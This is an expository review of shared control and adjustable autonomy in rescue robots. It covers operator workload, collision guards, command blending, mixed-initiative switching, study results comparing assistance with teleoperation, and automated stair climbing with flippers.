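# Shared control and adjustable autonomy in rescue robots

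## What does a rescue robot's operator have to do, and what can the robot take over?

A rescue robot is a machine that emergency crews send into places too dangerous or too tight for people, such as collapsed buildings, burnt-out factories and damaged reactors. Ground robots move on tracks, wheels or legs and carry cameras, lights and sometimes an arm. Crews searched the wreckage of the World Trade Center with such robots in 2001, and workers at the Fukushima nuclear plant drove them by hand in 2011 even though the robots had some autonomous abilities. *Requirements and challenges for autonomy and assistance functions for ground rescue robots* (Daun and von Stryk, 2023) reports that crews still typically run these robots by remote control in actual disasters, and that assistance functions can take some of the load off overloaded operators.

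### The parts of the job

A mission at a German chemical plant gives an idea of that load. A fire damaged the plant in November 2024, and two weeks later an explosive, shock-sensitive gas was found in one of its reactors. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators more than 200 metres away drove a robot through the dark, littered building to a valve and opened it with the robot's arm. They had pictures from three cameras and a drawing of the robot's joints. The drive took about ten minutes although the distance was short, and a member of the plant's crisis team helped them identify the right reactor on the screen.

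The operator steers by continuously setting a speed and a heading while watching a picture on a screen. On many tracked robots the operator also controls the flippers, small powered tracks on arms that swing up or down to climb obstacles. With four flippers, the operator has six quantities to control at once. Číhala, Pecka and colleagues (2025), in *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control?*, argue that one person can do this, contrary to what researchers have often assumed. It is still hard, partly because the operator has to remember where the flippers are. Fabian and von Stryk (2025), in *Hector UI*, call this strenuous and prone to error on rough ground, so their operator's screen includes a side view of the flippers and shows how far the robot is tilting.

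The operator also switches between cameras, turns and zooms them, and has to allow for the picture being out of date. The same screen shows the frame rate and the delay in the corner of each view. The operator has to use these pictures to maintain situation awareness, which means knowing where the robot is, what surrounds it and what it is about to do. Operators often stop driving to work this out. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) explains that operators often misjudge doorways because the door frame leaves the camera's view long before the robot reaches it, so an operator who already sees the next room may believe that the robot is through the door.

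While doing all this to move the robot around, the operator also looks for victims in the same pictures and tells the rest of the team what the robot has found.

Software can take over much of the driving. Lichtenfeld and colleagues list functions that build a map and locate the robot on it, estimate which ground the robot can cross, avoid collisions, reduce the risk of tipping over, drive to a point the operator has marked, and explore unmapped space. These functions depend on one another. For example, driving to a marked point requires the map, the terrain estimate and the help with stability. At the chemical plant, the operators knew in advance where the reactor stood, so driving to a marked point would have suited them well, but the only radio link with enough range could not support the research sensors and software.

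The search is harder to hand over. A robot can flag a possible victim and ask the operator to confirm it, as Fabian and von Stryk's system does. Lichtenfeld and colleagues expect object detectors to do worse after a fire, because burnt and deformed objects rarely appear in their training data. Some of the work calls for human judgement, such as deciding whether a victim is alive, weighing the risk of an action with incomplete information, and talking to the people the robot finds (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019, *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*). The robot and operator probably have to share the reporting, because a robot can record a map but a person still has to tell the team what matters in it.

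When the robot takes over some of the driving, the operator has less to do, and the work also changes. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators whose duties range from controlling the robot directly to watching camera feeds for long stretches and stepping in when something goes wrong. How well they do this depends partly on how the robot presents its autonomy to them.

### Blending commands and trading control

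In teleoperation, the operator commands every movement of the robot. Guarded teleoperation works the same way, except that the robot slows or stops itself to prevent a collision. Some papers call this safeguarded teleoperation or safe mode. In shared control, the operator and the robot both shape the same movement at the same time. The simplest version takes a weighted average of their commands. If the operator steers 30 degrees to the left, the robot's planner steers straight ahead, and the two commands have equal weight, the robot turns 15 degrees to the left.

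*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) classes guarded teleoperation as a kind of shared control that leaves the human a great deal of authority. A driver would still notice a difference between guarding and blending, because a guard only removes part of the operator's command, while a blend of the operator's and planner's commands can produce a movement that matches neither. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the planner steers right, a plain average of the two sends the robot into the pillar, so a practical design needs a better way to combine them.

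Other designs trade control between the operator and the robot, so that only one of them steers at a time. In Chiou and colleagues' system, the operator either drives with a gamepad or clicks on a map and leaves the robot to drive there. They describe this as switching between levels of autonomy. The level of autonomy is how much of a task the robot decides and does by itself, from teleoperation to full autonomy. A design whose level can change during a mission has adjustable autonomy, also called sliding or variable autonomy.

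Trading control lets the operator look away from the robot. Crandall and colleagues describe this using two durations. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot, on average, before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the robot back to its best. A teleoperated robot has almost no neglect time, because it stops doing anything useful when nobody is driving it. If a robot's neglect time is three times its interaction time, its operator could in principle look after three more robots while it works alone, or in a rescue could use that time to study the camera pictures. When the operator turns back to the robot, its performance may keep falling until they have worked out what state it is in. Blended control leaves the operator less to catch up on because they keep steering throughout, but it also gives them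 less time for other tasks.

### Four modes on one robot

Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States gave one wheeled robot, later used in a series of experiments, four levels of autonomy. The operator picks the level on a touch screen. The table draws on the 2005 paper by Bruemmer and colleagues and on an earlier description in *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue*, by Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble.

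| Mode | What the operator does | What the robot does by itself | When an operator might want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele | Commands every movement | Stops if communication fails | To push open a door or shift a chair |
| Safe | Commands every movement | Slows down and stops short of obstacles | To drive in tight spaces where the camera misses things |
| Shared | Gives a direction now and then, often at the robot's request | Finds its own way past nearby obstacles | To study the pictures while the robot gets through clutter |
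| Autonomous | Sets a task, such as searching an area on the map | Plans the route and drives it | When other work piles up or the radio link comes and goes |

In safe mode, the guard uses laser and sonar to measure the distance to obstacles. The robot calculates the highest speed from which it could still stop about two inches short of an obstacle, and slows in many small steps to stay below that speed. It therefore stops at the same distance however hard the operator pushes the stick, which makes its behaviour easy to predict. An obstacle to one side may slow the robot but does not stop it.

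An operator may want less autonomy when the robot has to push open a door that is ajar. The distance sensors detect the door as an obstacle, so in safe mode the robot stops two inches away and the operator cannot make it push. Tele mode removes this guard. The earlier robot let the operator override the guard but kept some protection through a resistance limit. It would then stop only when it met more resistance than the operator had allowed.

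The name of the shared mode is a little misleading, because the mode is closer to trading control in short turns than to blending two commands. The robot drives, reacting to what it senses within roughly six to ten metres. If it finds its path blocked, it may display a question about whether to continue left or right. When the operator moves the joystick, the robot yields briefly and then resumes driving.

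The Idaho robot used human-initiative switching, in which the user chooses the mode. In robot-initiative switching, only the robot changes the level of autonomy, and in mixed-initiative switching, either can. The term "mixed-initiative" has a confused history, and Jiang and Arkin (2015) tried to settle its meaning in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*. In their definition, people and robots take control from each other, or give it up, as opportunities arise during the mission. This control can range from the robot's motion to the mission's goal. It counts as mixed only if both the person and the robot have the authority to step in and take it.

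The last condition excludes many systems that are called mixed-initiative. Jiang and Arkin found that in many of them, only the human could take over from the other. They hold that the point of mixing is to let whichever of the two is better at the task at that moment take the lead, which is impossible if the robot can never lead. The term is still used loosely. Bruemmer and colleagues say that guarded teleoperation can count as mixed initiative, since the robot acts to prevent a collision. Chiou and colleagues point out that the level of autonomy doesn't change when it does so. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone whether a robot can take the controls or can only brake.

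With adjustable autonomy, the operator also has to keep track of the current mode. An operator who believes the guard is on when it is off may drive into a wall. Human-factors researchers call such slips mode errors. Fabian and von Stryk's screen changes its whole colour scheme with the mode to make them rarer.

### How researchers measure the burden

The most common way to measure an operator's workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. The "raw" score is the average of the six ratings. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) reports a test in drilling rather than rescue, in which ten people operated a two-armed robot. Their average score fell from 61.7 under teleoperation to 32.9 when the robot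 did part of the work itself. In the second condition, the averages for the six individual ratings ranged from 27.5 to 40.0.

Kosch and colleagues, cited in *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), value the NASA-TLX questionnaire for its simplicity but argue that its total score may obscure which factors cause the load. A robot that reduces physical effort but frustrates its operator could get the same total as one that demands more effort but causes less frustration. Operators also give their ratings after the mission, so the ratings cannot show when the workload was highest. The questionnaire's construction has also been criticised. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires, gives it 38% against a checklist of good practice in its entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025). *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theoretical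 and methodological problems of measuring mental workload.

A secondary task is an extra task that experimenters give people during the main one, either to increase their workload or to see how much attention they have to spare. Crandall and colleagues used such tasks to estimate neglect time, by tracking how a robot's performance changed while its operator was busy with something else. In the rescue experiment of *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), participants looked for victims, got the robot to an endpoint within a time limit and did a parallel task unrelated to the robot. This method is weakened by people's freedom to choose how they divide their effort. Someone who cares more about the victims will neglect the extra task, and their poor result on it will look like a sign of heavy workload. The experimenters told participants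 to treat all three tasks as equally important, which helps only as far as they comply.

Completion time and collisions are easier to record, but neither shows how hard the operator had to work, and a fast run may have missed a victim. Collisions are also rare enough in a short trial that some researchers count near misses as well. Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, analysed "critical incidents", situations in which the robot could have damaged itself, the victim or the surroundings. Guarded teleoperation makes such counts harder to interpret, because the robot stops before a wall whether or not the operator knew it was there. An operator who is completely lost can therefore still finish a run without a collision.

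Bruemmer and colleagues used a joystick that vibrated whenever the operator kept pushing in a direction the robot had already blocked, and they counted the vibrations as errors. A vibration can mean that the operator steered badly or did not understand why the robot had stopped, and the count does not separate the two. As an indirect measure of workload, they counted joystick messages, one for every change of more than a tenth in the stick's position. That number tends to fall almost automatically when the robot does more of the steering, and in safe mode it also rose with the length of the run.

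Číhala and colleagues measure load in a similar way, by adding up the time for which the operator holds each button or stick. Two buttons held for one second count the same as one button held for two. The measure is objective and easy to collect, and it can assign a load to a single obstacle. However, it registers only hand movements, and much of the work with an unreliable robot is watching. Číhala and colleagues report from field trials that making up for the mistakes of automatic flipper control can take nearly as much effort as working the flippers by hand. Some of that effort is counted as extra steering, but an operator who waits with both thumbs off the controls to see whether a flipper will swing the wrong way adds nothing to the total. Heart rate might pick up some of that strain, but they consider it too slow to reveal the load of one particular obstacle.

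## Does it help to let the robot stop, slow or steer itself around obstacles?

### How a guard sets the speed

The most basic way a robot can help its driver is to brake before it hits something. Engineers at a US Navy laboratory in San Diego built this into a security robot in the 1980s, because steering by camera tires people even in good conditions. *Enhancing Functionality and Autonomy in Man-Portable Robots* (Pacis, Everett and colleagues, 2004) describes that early work and the Idaho robot's collision guard, which repeats the same few steps many times a second.

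The robot combines the readings from its laser, infrared sensors and sonar into regions that show how safely it can move in each direction. It then uses its current speed to calculate the last moment at which braking would still prevent a collision, which the designers call the event horizon. Until then, the robot carries out the operator's command unchanged. When that moment arrives, it slows down, measures again and repeats the calculation.

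Ordinary braking physics gives the speed limit. A robot that brakes at a steady rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. To stop 5 centimetres (about two inches) short of an obstacle d metres away, it has to fit that distance into d − 0.05, so the highest safe speed is

v = √(2a(d − 0.05))

Suppose the robot can brake at 0.5 m/s². Its speed limit is then about 0.97 m/s when a wall is one metre away and 0.5 m/s when it is 30 centimetres away. If the operator holds the stick at 0.8 m/s, the robot drives at that speed until the wall is 69 centimetres away. It then scales the command down to the limit, which falls to 0.22 m/s at 10 centimetres, and stops at 5 centimetres.

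The formula assumes that the brakes act at once and grip as expected. At 0.97 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second carries the robot nearly 10 centimetres, twice the safety margin, so the designer has to lower the permitted speed at one metre to about 0.93 m/s. Loose ground is a bigger problem, because if gravel halves the deceleration, a robot travelling at 0.97 m/s needs 1.9 metres to stop and hits the wall.

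*Robotic guarded motion system and method*, the patent on the Idaho guard, describes a simpler rule. The robot watches a distance proportional to its speed and, if it detects anything within that distance, reduces its speed on each pass through the control loop. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a proportional rule that is safe at top speed is more cautious than necessary at lower speeds. A robot with the brakes assumed above needs one metre to stop from 1 m/s and only 25 centimetres from 0.5 m/s, but at the lower speed the proportional rule would start slowing it at 50 centimetres. The robot would therefore take somewhat longer to get through tight places.

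The calculation runs on the robot, so a slow radio link does not delay braking. The Idaho robot also monitors the quality of its sensor readings and may limit its speed if the laser fails and it has only sonar. According to Pacis and colleagues, tests at the Idaho laboratory showed that operators trusted the robot more because it always stopped at the same distance, and that they could give it commands "with near impunity". This is the developers' own judgement of their system, and it applies only to obstacles that the sensors detect.

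### Mixing two steering commands

With blending, the robot also contributes some of the steering. The weighted average that reaches the motors is

u = (1 − k) · operator + k · robot

where k is the robot's share, from 0 (the operator alone) to 1 (the robot alone). Imagine a fallen cabinet on the right-hand side of a corridor. The operator has not noticed it and drives straight ahead at 0.6 m/s. The robot's avoidance software calls for 0.4 m/s and a left turn of 20 degrees per second. With k at 0.5, the robot drives at 0.5 m/s and turns left at 10 degrees per second. With k at 0.8, it slows to 0.44 m/s and turns at 16 degrees per second.

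With this formula, the software can't always stop the robot. If the software commands a full stop while the operator commands 0.6 m/s, an equal blend still drives the robot into the cabinet at 0.3 m/s. A cautious designer would therefore add a safety check after the blend that can stop the robot.

*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (Pappas, Chiou and colleagues, 2020) describes such a blend for disaster robots, with k fixed at 0.5. The robot's half is adapted from VFH+, an established obstacle-avoidance method. VFH+ divides the laser scan into narrow sectors, marks the blocked ones and looks for gaps. In a narrow gap it aims for the middle, and in a wide one it considers a heading near either edge. It normally prefers headings towards a known goal, but a search robot often has none, so Pappas and colleagues replaced the goal with "straight ahead". The robot's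 half of the command therefore includes a turn only when there is something to avoid.

With k fixed at 0.5, an operator who asks for a turn of 40 degrees per second in open space gets only 20, because the robot's half of the command is always straight ahead. Pappas and colleagues expect an adjustable k to work better. They would give the robot more weight when the operator is overloaded or the radio link is poor, and the operator more weight when the robot is stuck or has to squeeze through a narrow corridor. They suggest keeping the operator's weight between 0.3 and 0.7, based on informal observation.

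Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, offer a principle for setting k: it should depend on how confident the robot is that it has guessed the operator's aim correctly. They studied a robot arm reaching for objects, but the mathematics is the same for driving. One simple measure of confidence is

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the goal the robot has guessed and D is a distance beyond which it has no confidence at all. With D set at 2 metres, a guessed goal 1.5 metres away gives a confidence of 0.25, and one 0.5 metres away gives 0.75. A timid robot raises k along with its confidence but stops at a ceiling, so it never takes over completely. An aggressive one takes charge as soon as its confidence passes a threshold.

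Eight students tried both versions on easy and hard grasps, with the robot's guess sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the grasp was hard and the guess was right, all eight were faster with aggressive help. When the guess was wrong, timid help was faster. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot guesses wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. A test with eight people and one arm can't establish that threshold for other robots, but it does suggest that aggressive help requires very accurate guesses. On easy grasps, some students preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

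The distance measure is crude for driving, since an operator who passes close to one doorway on the way to another would raise the robot's confidence in the wrong one. Dragan and Srinivasa got better guesses by considering the whole path so far. If that path is a long detour for reaching goal A but nearly direct for goal B, then B is the likelier goal. Both methods need a list of possible goals, and in a half-collapsed building there may not be one, because the operator may be driving into a room to find out what is there.

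The operator's command and the software's can also cancel each other out. If the operator drives forward and the software commands the same speed backwards, an equal blend of the two keeps the robot still. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that some other operator command will always get it moving again, unless the software opposes every possible command with exactly the weight needed to cancel it. The robot is therefore unlikely to get stuck permanently, but the operator may still lose time finding a command that works.

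Later work made k depend on more than the robot's guess. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that it should also reflect the robot's confidence in the user and differ from one user to another. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained a controller to give the operator more weight wherever there are several ways past an obstacle. This would help when the operator steers to one side of a pillar and the robot steers to the other. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025), the robot predicts the area the operator is heading for and replans its own path to suit, instead of averaging the two steering commands.

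### Letting the robot drive, with a human to redirect it

Bruemmer and colleagues ran two experiments with members of the public to compare the Idaho robot's safe mode, in which it only guards against collisions, with its shared mode, in which it drives.

In one trial, 107 visitors to a science exposition each had 60 seconds to find five objects, including two mannequins, a stuffed dog and a mock bomb, in an arena of office dividers and pylons. Visitors who let the robot drive found 2.87 objects on average, and those who drove with the guard found 2.35. *I call shotgun!* (Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues, 2004) had already reported better results with the robot driving, from a trial with over 100 novices. It also reported that people did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only intermittent directions. The two papers probably describe the same trial, so they should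 not count as two confirmations.

A gain of half an object in a minute is considerable, but a trained operator might gain less. The visitors' average age was 14, the youngest was three, and none had any practice at driving before the clock started. An untrained person spends a good part of those 60 seconds learning how the joystick behaves, and a robot that drives itself removes much of this difficulty. The arena also had a flat floor, where finding a way past obstacles is much simpler than on rubble.

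The other comparison tested whether the robot's driving helps only a lone operator with too much to do, or also someone who can concentrate on driving. Bruemmer and colleagues split the job among teams of six, mostly school students. Two people worked the camera, two drove, and two navigated with a printed map that showed the locations of three mannequins. Each of the 20 teams had to find all three and used only one of the two modes. Teams that let the robot drive averaged 466.8 seconds and 16.8 navigation errors, compared with 641.1 seconds and 25.1 errors for teams that drove with the guard.

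The difference in time is more convincing than the difference in errors. The errors are joystick vibrations, which occur when a driver pushes toward a blocked direction, and a longer run gives more opportunities for them. Dividing the averages gives about 2.2 errors a minute with the robot driving and 2.3 with the guard, so the robot's driving shortened the runs but barely changed the error rate. Some drivers also came to rely on the robot more than on their teammates. When told to turn, they sometimes refused and said it was better to let the robot choose the path.

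Both comparisons favour letting the robot do more of the steering, at least for beginners on a flat floor. Neither included plain teleoperation, so they can't show whether the guard itself helped.

### The doorway problem

A guard that stops the robot before a collision can leave it stuck in a doorway if the operator misjudges the approach. When the robot is slightly off centre, its laser detects the door frame and the guard correctly stops it. But the frame has already left the camera picture, so the operator sees an open room and pushes the stick forward to no effect, and the stop looks like a fault.

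When the Idaho robot stopped in this way, its screen showed the reason with red ovals beside a drawing of the wheels. If an object was close to the left wheels, for example, the ovals showed that the robot could not turn. People sometimes overlooked them, so the designers also made the joystick resist any push in a blocked direction. An operator can feel this resistance while watching the camera picture, but must still work out what is in the way and how far to back up.

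The robot builds a map of the floor plan from its laser readings as it moves, and the software raises the walls to make a simple three-dimensional scene. The operator can view this scene from the robot's position or from high above. When the robot is in a doorway, the view from above shows its outline between the door posts, which no forward-facing camera can show. The map also contains the information the robot uses to stop automatically.

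Bruemmer and colleagues tested the map with 64 visitors to a science centre in St Louis, mostly high school students. Everyone drove with the guard on and had three minutes to explore as much as they could of a maze built from dividers and artificial rocks and trees. Half saw the camera picture, and the other half saw the three-dimensional map in its place. The two groups explored about the same amount. Those with the map made 11.0 navigation errors on average, against 14.3 for those with video, and they moved the joystick less (about 1,058 recorded movements against 1,229). The groups felt almost equally in control, with average ratings of 7.2 out of 10 for the map and 7.1 for video.

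Every run lasted exactly three minutes, so run length can't explain this difference in errors. The map seems to have helped people understand where the robot could not go. It also needed less radio capacity: 64,000 bits per second for the whole interface, against 3 million for the video alone. That could determine whether a robot is usable behind layers of concrete. However, the visitors were only exploring, and a map made from laser readings at one height will not show whether a shape on the floor is a person. Bruemmer and colleagues expected the best screen to combine map and video. They did not count how often people got stuck in doorways or test the ovals and the resisting joystick separately.

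### Comparisons with plain teleoperation

The cleanest test of whether this kind of help beats none took place in an office. *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System* (Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues, 2011) used a telepresence robot, a screen and camera on wheels that lets someone attend a meeting remotely. The software falls between a guard and a blend. It simulates where the operator's command would take the robot. If the robot would collide with something, the software searches for a similar command, up to 20 degrees away from the original, that avoids the collision. If it finds none, the robot stays where it is.

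The width of this search is a compromise, because a narrower search lets the operator drive right up to a person but does less to guide the robot through a tight doorway.

Twenty-four adults who had never used the robot drove it over the internet around a course of tables, chairs and whiteboards, once with the assistance and once without. With it they hit an average of 1.08 obstacles instead of 3.46, but took 199.4 seconds instead of 135.0. Much of the extra time came from stalls, when the software found no safe command and the robot would not move. After 30 seconds without progress, an experimenter moved it by hand. Takayama and colleagues also report the times with 30 seconds deducted for each stall, which imply about 21 stalls in the 24 assisted runs. Even after the deduction, the assisted runs were 38 seconds slower. In a building that nobody can enter, a stall could end the mission because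 no one could free the robot by hand.

A second analysis in the same paper seems to conflict with these findings. Once it included the drivers' spatial ability, their gaming experience and how far they felt in control of events in their lives, the assistance no longer had a significant effect on time or collisions. The simple comparison is probably more reliable, because everyone drove both with and without assistance. A person's spatial ability is the same in both runs, so it cannot explain why one was slower than the other. The second analysis does show that drivers differ a great deal. Those with good spatial ability finished in 147.8 seconds on average, and the rest in 190.2.

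Pappas and colleagues found that their blend reduced run times as well as collisions. Three expert operators each drove a simulated disaster site eight times, half with the blend and half without. The experimenters delayed every command by one second, cut the video to 2.5 frames per second and moved some of the obstacles between runs. Runs with the blend averaged 158.3 seconds and 0.25 collisions, compared with 205.1 seconds and 2.8 collisions without it.

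The delay probably explains much of the contrast with the office robot, whose drivers had to have a connection with less than 0.3 seconds of lag. At half a metre per second, a robot with a one-second delay travels 50 centimetres before it responds to the stick. Operators driving without help had to move, stop and wait to see what had happened. They often overcorrected, so the robot swung from side to side and hit things even in straight corridors. With the blend, operators only had to indicate a rough direction, and the robot made the small corrections itself without delay. The blend also never kept the robot from moving, and the operators' pushes on the stick seem to have carried it through places where VFH+ alone might have got stuck.

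The study had only three drivers, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The statistical tests treat the runs as independent, even though the same three people drove all of them. The runs also took place in a simulator, with a helper designed for exactly those conditions.

Part of the benefit of a guard may also come from driving more slowly. Rea, Rahmani and Bruce had people drive a robot remotely at various speed and acceleration settings, with no help avoiding obstacles. Lower top speeds reduced workload and collisions, and the drivers took only slightly longer. Takayama and colleagues' assisted drivers had fewer collisions but were much slower, so a speed limit alone might have given them some of the same protection without the stalls. A fair test of a guard would compare it with teleoperation at a reduced top speed as well as at full speed. Slower driving can't explain Pappas and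 colleagues' result, because their assisted runs were faster.

Other comparisons are less favourable to the robot. In *A shared control approach for obstacle avoidance in robot supported USAR*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University, Dudzińska and Herskind (2021) simulated a search through a house with obstacles that only the robot could detect, which should have strongly favoured shared control. Near an obstacle, the robot took over some or all of the steering, and a sound alerted the operator that control had changed. This help did not significantly change how long people took. The only significant difference on the questionnaires favoured plain teleoperation, and most of the other results leaned the same way.

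*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) reports 50 trials with a four-legged robot. The robot never hit anything, whether or not drivers had help avoiding obstacles. The help did not make driving measurably safer, perhaps because drivers could already avoid the obstacles without it. People rated driving without help as slightly easier.

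By contrast, *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) shows a clear gain for people steering with a keyboard. The software estimates where the user wants to go and blends its own steering with theirs. Users reached the goal in 97.3% of trials, had no collisions in the trials analysed, and needed less time and fewer key presses than without help. A keyboard is a clumsy way to steer at up to 3 m/s, so there was a lot for the software to improve.

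These results suggest that help with obstacles is most useful when manual driving goes badly because of a delayed link, poor camera images or a crude controller. Rescue robots often have the first two problems. With a good link and a competent driver, the help may prevent few collisions and slow the work.

The evidence that this assistance lightens the operator's mental load is weaker. Takayama and colleagues asked their drivers about workload with NASA-TLX and found no significant difference between assisted and unassisted driving. Pappas and colleagues did not measure workload, although they thought that their operators found the delays draining. An experiment by Crandall and colleagues gives a reason to expect little relief. Students steered a simulated robot that followed the joystick while avoiding obstacles, with arithmetic problems and a second robot as secondary tasks. They had to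 give the first robot nearly constant attention to keep it working at a modest level. After being ignored for 30 seconds, it had stopped achieving anything, while a robot that could follow a series of points on a map still worked at about 40% of its capacity.

### When the job involves looking around

A robot that drives to a chosen point on its own would give the operator more time to look at the camera images. Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues tested this in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), with 20 people and a telepresence robot in a mock apartment. In one condition, participants drove the robot, which slowed automatically near obstacles. In the other, they clicked on a map and the robot drove to that point, though they could switch back to the first mode at any time.

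Everyone did two errands in each condition. In the simple one, they had to find the resident (played by another robot), exchange greetings and drive back to the charger. In the complex one, they had to check whether the front door was shut and the kitchen tap was running, and look for objects on the floor that might trip someone.

| Measure | Simple errand, guarded | Simple errand, autonomous | Complex errand, guarded | Complex errand, autonomous |
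|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own performance, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Frustration, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| People who completed every part, out of 20 | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |

Olatunji and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance on the simple errand and reduced it on the complex one. Participants' ratings fit that conclusion, but their task results do not. Slightly more people completed the simple errand with guarded driving than with the autonomous mode, and the reverse was true for the complex errand, but both differences are too small to mean much. In the complex errand, nine people spotted the object in the robot's path with the autonomous mode and eight with guarded driving. The study is therefore better evidence of how the two modes felt to participants than of how well they worked.

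Twelve of the 20 participants switched from the autonomous mode to guarded driving at some point, nine of them during the complex errand. Some were unsure what the robot was doing, or feared that it would hit something. Others wanted to turn it a little to look at something, which is tedious to do by clicking on a map. Both errands took place in the same apartment, and the complex one was complex because there were more things to inspect. The robot took the most direct route to its destination, but someone inspecting a home wants to stop and look around along the way. A search for victims is much more like the complex errand than the simple one.

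This may be why the robot's driving did better in the Idaho experiments, which also involved searching. There the operator could redirect the robot at any moment by pushing the joystick, without first choosing a destination. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the robots, tasks and people all differed between the studies.

Whether the operator and the robot steer together or take turns may also matter less than one would expect. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared shared control with switching control on a simulated telepresence robot that had to keep away from toxic pools. The researchers expected shared control to be less demanding, but the two methods led to similar outcomes. In an earlier study by the same team, people had preferred switching, mainly because it made them feel in control.

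### What the sensors miss

The guard in the mock apartment did not prevent every collision. Three people hit something during the simple errand and four during the complex one, mostly walls, a table and chairs. The guard was only meant to slow the robot, so a driver who kept going could still hit things. The robot also occasionally hit objects when driving itself, because its laser scanned a single horizontal plane and missed anything that stuck out above or below it. Takayama and colleagues' robot had the same weakness, and its collisions were usually with tables, chairs and people's feet.

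These are small accidents in an office or an apartment. In a damaged building the same blind spot could lead to the loss of the robot, because a laser pointed straight ahead detects neither a cable hanging above its beam nor a hole in the floor below it. It can't distinguish a flight of stairs leading down from open space. The operator may also be driving faster by then, having learned that the robot stops before it hits anything. Dust can produce false readings, which would make a guard stop the robot for obstacles that are not there. A guard that treats everything at laser height as a wall would stop a tracked robot at the foot of the rubble it has to climb.

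## Does automating stairs and rubble crossing relieve the operator?

A tracked robot crossing rubble has to drive into obstacles it can't steer around, and whether it gets over them depends largely on its flippers. They lift the tracks onto an obstacle when set at a good angle, but a bad angle can tip the robot over backwards or leave it stranded on its belly.

Many of these robots have two main tracks and a flipper at each corner. Four-track robots have no main tracks and drive on the flippers. This makes them lighter and slightly more manoeuvrable, but they get stuck more easily because nothing under the body can pull them off an obstacle. In both designs the operator has to set the speed, the heading and the angle of each flipper.

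Číhala and colleagues had the operator control the robot with an Xbox controller. The left stick drove the robot, and the right stick tilted whichever flippers the operator selected by holding down buttons, one for each flipper. Two flippers could move together, but only at the same speed, so the operator still could not control all six quantities independently at once.

### One flight of stairs

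Stairs are easier to automate than rubble because the steps are all alike and the left and right flippers can move together. Endo, Watanabe and Nagatani (2017), in *Stair Climbing Control for 4-DOF Tracked Vehicle Based on Internal Sensors*, worked out what the flippers should do at each point of a climb. Their robot had main tracks 47 cm long and flippers that added 15.5 cm at each end. The software was given the slope of the stairs and the spacing and number of steps in advance, and it measured the robot's tilt.

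At the bottom step, the main danger is slipping. The front flippers should meet the edge of the step at the angle that gives the ridges on their tracks the best grip. Measured from the floor, that angle is arctan(1/μ) plus a small correction for the flipper's shape, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Endo and colleagues used a μ of 0.74, which gives about 64 degrees. As the robot tilts up, the flippers have to fold down relative to its body to keep that angle. When the body has tilted 30 degrees, they are at 34 degrees to it. The rear flippers stay just above the floor to catch the robot if it starts to tip backwards.

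Once the robot lies along the slope of the stairs, the main danger is falling. Both pairs of flippers extend in line with the main tracks to form one flat surface 78 cm long. The method requires this surface to be at least twice as long as the distance between two step edges, so that the robot bridges the gaps.

The robot also has to point straight up the stairs, because a robot that turns can fall sideways. Slipping tracks make it hard to measure the heading directly, so the software calculates it from gravity. A robot that has turned on a slope leans to one side, and the heading error φ follows from

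sin φ = sin(lean) / sin(slope)

On a 30-degree staircase, a robot leaning 5 degrees to one side is pointing 10 degrees off course, and its main tracks turn it back.

At the top of the stairs, the robot can tip forward over the last edge and slam onto the floor. To soften the landing, the front flippers reach down towards the upper floor before the robot's weight passes the edge. Endo and colleagues set them to allow a drop of 5 cm on the 30-degree stairs.

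Going down is harder to start because this robot has no sensor that can detect the top edge of the stairs. It reverses towards them with its rear flippers pushing its back end up slightly. When the flippers drop over the edge and the main tracks reach it, the body returns to level, and the software detects from this where the stairs begin.

The robot took 40 seconds to climb four steps with edges 20 cm apart. It spent about 20 seconds tilting onto the stairs, 10 climbing and 10 levelling off at the top. It completed all five trials on each of three staircases, which had slopes of up to 45 degrees. The stairs were clean mock-ups, and a broken or littered step would violate the assumption that all steps are alike.

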